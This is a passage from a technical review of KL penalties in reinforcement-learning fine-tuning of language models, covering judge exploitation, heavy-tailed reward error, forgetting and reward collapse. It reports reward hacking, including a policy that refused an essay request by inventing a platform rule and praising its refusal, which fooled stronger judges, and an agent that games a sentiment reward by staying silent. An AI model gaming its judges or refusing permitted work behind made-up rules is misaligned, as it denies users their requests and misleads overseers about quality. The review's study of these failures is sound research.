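This is a good reason to stay near the starting model, but a penalty is only one way to do so. If the true score depends mainly on how far the policy has moved, stopping training when that score peaks works as well as using a penalty to hold the policy at that distance. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score in the 2023 experiments.

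Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b as the trusted judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, which run from 0 to 9. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first, the policy's reward kept climbing while the trusted judge's scores fell. The policies exploited the judge in a similar way at all five KL coefficients tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

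The log-odds identity suggests why. Suppose the reference model uses a trick in one response in 1,000, and the trick raises the reward by one standard deviation, which is 1 after GRPO's rescaling. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the trick in 96% of responses. Keeping that share below 1% would require a β above 0.43, which would limit real improvements of the same size just as much.

The sweep covers one policy model and one judge, and it doesn't test larger coefficients. It is still good evidence against relying on the coefficients in common use.

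Changing the judge made more difference. Judges that were trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and that reasoned before scoring, produced policies that the trusted judge rated highly. But those policies had learned to fool the trusted judge too. In one example, the user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, and the policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

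Those runs had no KL penalty, so it's unclear whether one would have suppressed the trick. They do show that a high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove quality, although falling scores from that judge are still good evidence of exploitation. Stopping early is a reasonable alternative to the penalty, but it needs a check the policy hasn't learned to fool, such as people reading the outputs.

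### Rare responses with very large errors

Even a very tight KL limit doesn't help when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy's true quality may be no better than the reference model's.

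To build such a policy, pick a threshold t and let the policy score above it in a share α = 10/t of its responses. The average reward rises by roughly 10 or more, whatever the threshold. If the reference model exceeds t with probability q, the divergence is

α · ln(α/q) + (1 − α) · ln( (1 − α)/(1 − q) ).

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t², with an exponential tail, where q = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
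|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by exploiting the reward more rarely but more severely. The χ² divergence would stay at about 100 in every row. With the exponential tail, the gain always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence.

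Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Weakening the penalty improves the outcome in this case, so the error's light tail, rather than the penalty, protects the policy.

The reward models tested seem to be light-tailed. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B, were roughly normally distributed over 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

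A bounded reward rules out this failure and is a simpler safeguard than a reference model, but it doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation. The judges in the 2026 sweep couldn't score anything above 9, and the policies still exploited them. The more likely cause there is a failure of the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. A judge's errors can cluster on particular kinds of response, and training can push the policy toward those responses.

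### Staying close to a model that only predicts people

Developers also hope the penalty will stop a policy from doing things that the people who produced the training data would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can't be relied on for this, because the reference model is only a prediction of those people's behaviour.

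The problem arises partly because KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1% because the data don't rule it out. The divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model imitates them very well. A policy that also takes the action 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

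Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people act, and each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its initial weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and some event that hasn't happened yet.
2. Write a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
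3. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change that ratio.
5. Once the event happens, a policy can switch to the high-reward behaviour at a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, the switch adds at most 14 nats to the KL divergence in total, no matter how long the agent runs afterwards. Collecting more data makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, so Δ grows, but extremely slowly.

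Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the Mixtral-8x7B base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, because either the reward outweighed it once the agent found a good strategy, or it was so strong that the agent never started to learn. So they built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

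With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its KL limit on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Making the conversations longer under the same total limit lowered the divergence per token but didn't make silence less frequent, so total divergence is more informative to monitor.

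The experiment shows that a policy can push a predictive model into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, and the theorem's practical importance depends on that. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of today's systems.

Developers usually measure the penalty from an SFT model rather than a raw predictor of web text. This helps only partly, because supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to predict demonstrations, and the demonstrations can't cover every new situation. Another option, which the theorem allows for, is to set a tight limit on divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, but this would leave little room for learning. Learning just two tasks that the reference model completes 1% of the time would use up nearly all of a lifetime limit of 10 nats.

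Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit and change the reference. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrators.

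Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Under the proposal, this benefit depends more than any other on having a reference model, and specifically a cautious one. Replacing KL with total variation distance would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect reference, only actions that maximise the flawed reward would then gain probability.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

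Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text, using GRPO with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model learned faster on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, and scored higher at most steps, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The unpenalised model also did worse on general benchmarks, and its performance fluctuated more. In the CARE-RFT experiments, an ordinary KL penalty preserved most of the calibration that training otherwise damaged.

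To keep the benefit with less restraint on learning, Hong and colleagues weaken the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. If a share d of the attempts at a question fail, they multiply β for the correct ones by

1 − exp( e · (d − 1) ).

The multiplier is 0.74 when half the attempts fail and 0.24 when nine in ten fail. The final model, which also used a correction for long wrong answers, scored 66.2 on MathVista, up from the starting model's 57.8, and 48.9 on MMMU, a general benchmark, up from 47.6.

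These results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting without any penalty. Lambert also cites a visual navigation task whose rules changed between training and testing. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

But on-policy training can also forget a great deal, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on general chat with a learned reward model. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems:

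| Chat training | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 45.9% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| No penalty | 4.1% | 35.0% | 56.0% |
| Reverse KL | 34.4% | 41.2% | 23.6% |
| Forward KL | 35.8% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8% | 52.2% | 62.2% |
| CoKL | 36.4% | 52.5% | 62.2% |

CoKL, the paper's method, compares the policy with the reference model only on correct answers, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those answers to sum to one. The policy can therefore move probability from wrong answers to correct ones without a penalty, as long as the correct answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. If the reward is for correctness on the same prompts, the optimum is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. An ordinary KL penalty reaches that optimum only as β approaches zero.

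CoKL also let the models learn the new task. The smallest model's chat score was 74.4 with CoKL, 74.0 with no penalty and 69.3 with forward KL on correct answers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the two regularised methods scored almost the same, at 51.3 and 51.1.

All the penalties in this experiment applied to a store of up to 512 old mathematics prompts, not to the chat data, so much of the benefit probably came from continued training on mathematics. Forward KL on correct answers is in effect supervised training on the old model's stored solutions, and it retained about as much as CoKL did. The theorem about CoKL's optimum doesn't cover this case, because the reward and the penalty applied to different prompts.

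The largest model scored 32 points lower with a reverse KL penalty than with no penalty. The researchers had chosen the penalty's coefficient of 0.001 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a poor setting or an unstable run may explain the drop.

The conflict with *RL's Razor* is probably smaller than it looks, because training for 600 to 800 steps against a learned reward model may have moved these policies much further than training on right-or-wrong rewards did in that study.

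Training on earlier material seems to protect a model's existing abilities at least as well as an ordinary KL penalty on the new task. The frozen reference model can supply the old answers for this training, but so can saved data. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty in InstructGPT and, as Lambert notes, still mixed in training on pretraining text to repair losses on public benchmarks.

### Collapse when a model rewards its own confidence

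When no one can check answers, some developers reward a model for being confident in its own output. This risks collapse, because the model can raise the reward by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four such rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the main runs, which had no KL penalty, accuracy on programming problems rose early and then stalled or fell.

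They repeated the training with β = 0.005. The table gives the peak and final accuracy of each run on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| What the reward measures | No penalty: peak, final | β = 0.005: peak, final |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of next-token probabilities from uniform | 15.2%, 9.3% | 15.0%, 13.0% |
| Low entropy of next-token probabilities | 16.6%, 13.9% | 16.0%, 12.7% |
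| Probability of the response itself | 15.1%, 13.9% | 15.3%, 14.2% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0%, 13.3% | 15.9%, 14.1% |

The final figures aren't directly comparable because the runs ended at different steps. In the first row, the unpenalised figure comes from step 200 and the penalised one from step 80. Response lengths for that reward can be compared at closer steps. They started above 7,000 tokens and had fallen below 1,000 by step 90 without the penalty, and to about 1,460 by step 80 with it. The penalty seems to have slowed the collapse but not prevented it.

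For the other three rewards, the penalty mostly changed how the policies collapsed. Policies trained without it ended up writing close to the maximum of 8,192 tokens with almost no variety, while those trained with it wrote short answers of 1,000 to 1,200 tokens.

Training on real test results avoided collapse without a KL penalty. That policy reached 15.4% accuracy and still wrote about 5,300 tokens per response. Stopping the confidence reward early also worked. When Jin and colleagues switched from the first reward in the table to real tests at step 50, accuracy reached 15.1%, but switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. Collapse may also depend on the model, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 41.5% when trained on the same reward and 34.6% when trained on real tests.

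Agents that take many turns can collapse for a different reason. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0). GLM-5 and Kimi's recent models were also trained without a penalty toward a reference model.

Lambert identifies the main danger in these long runs as a growing gap between the policy that generated the text and the policy being updated. The gap opens because trajectories take many turns, some of the text comes from older versions of the policy, and different software computes the probabilities during generation and training. In TMax, training was stable below five turns and became less stable beyond ten. Comparing the policy with a frozen reference model doesn't measure this gap. Newer methods measure it directly and exclude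 tokens from the update when the two policies differ too much on them.
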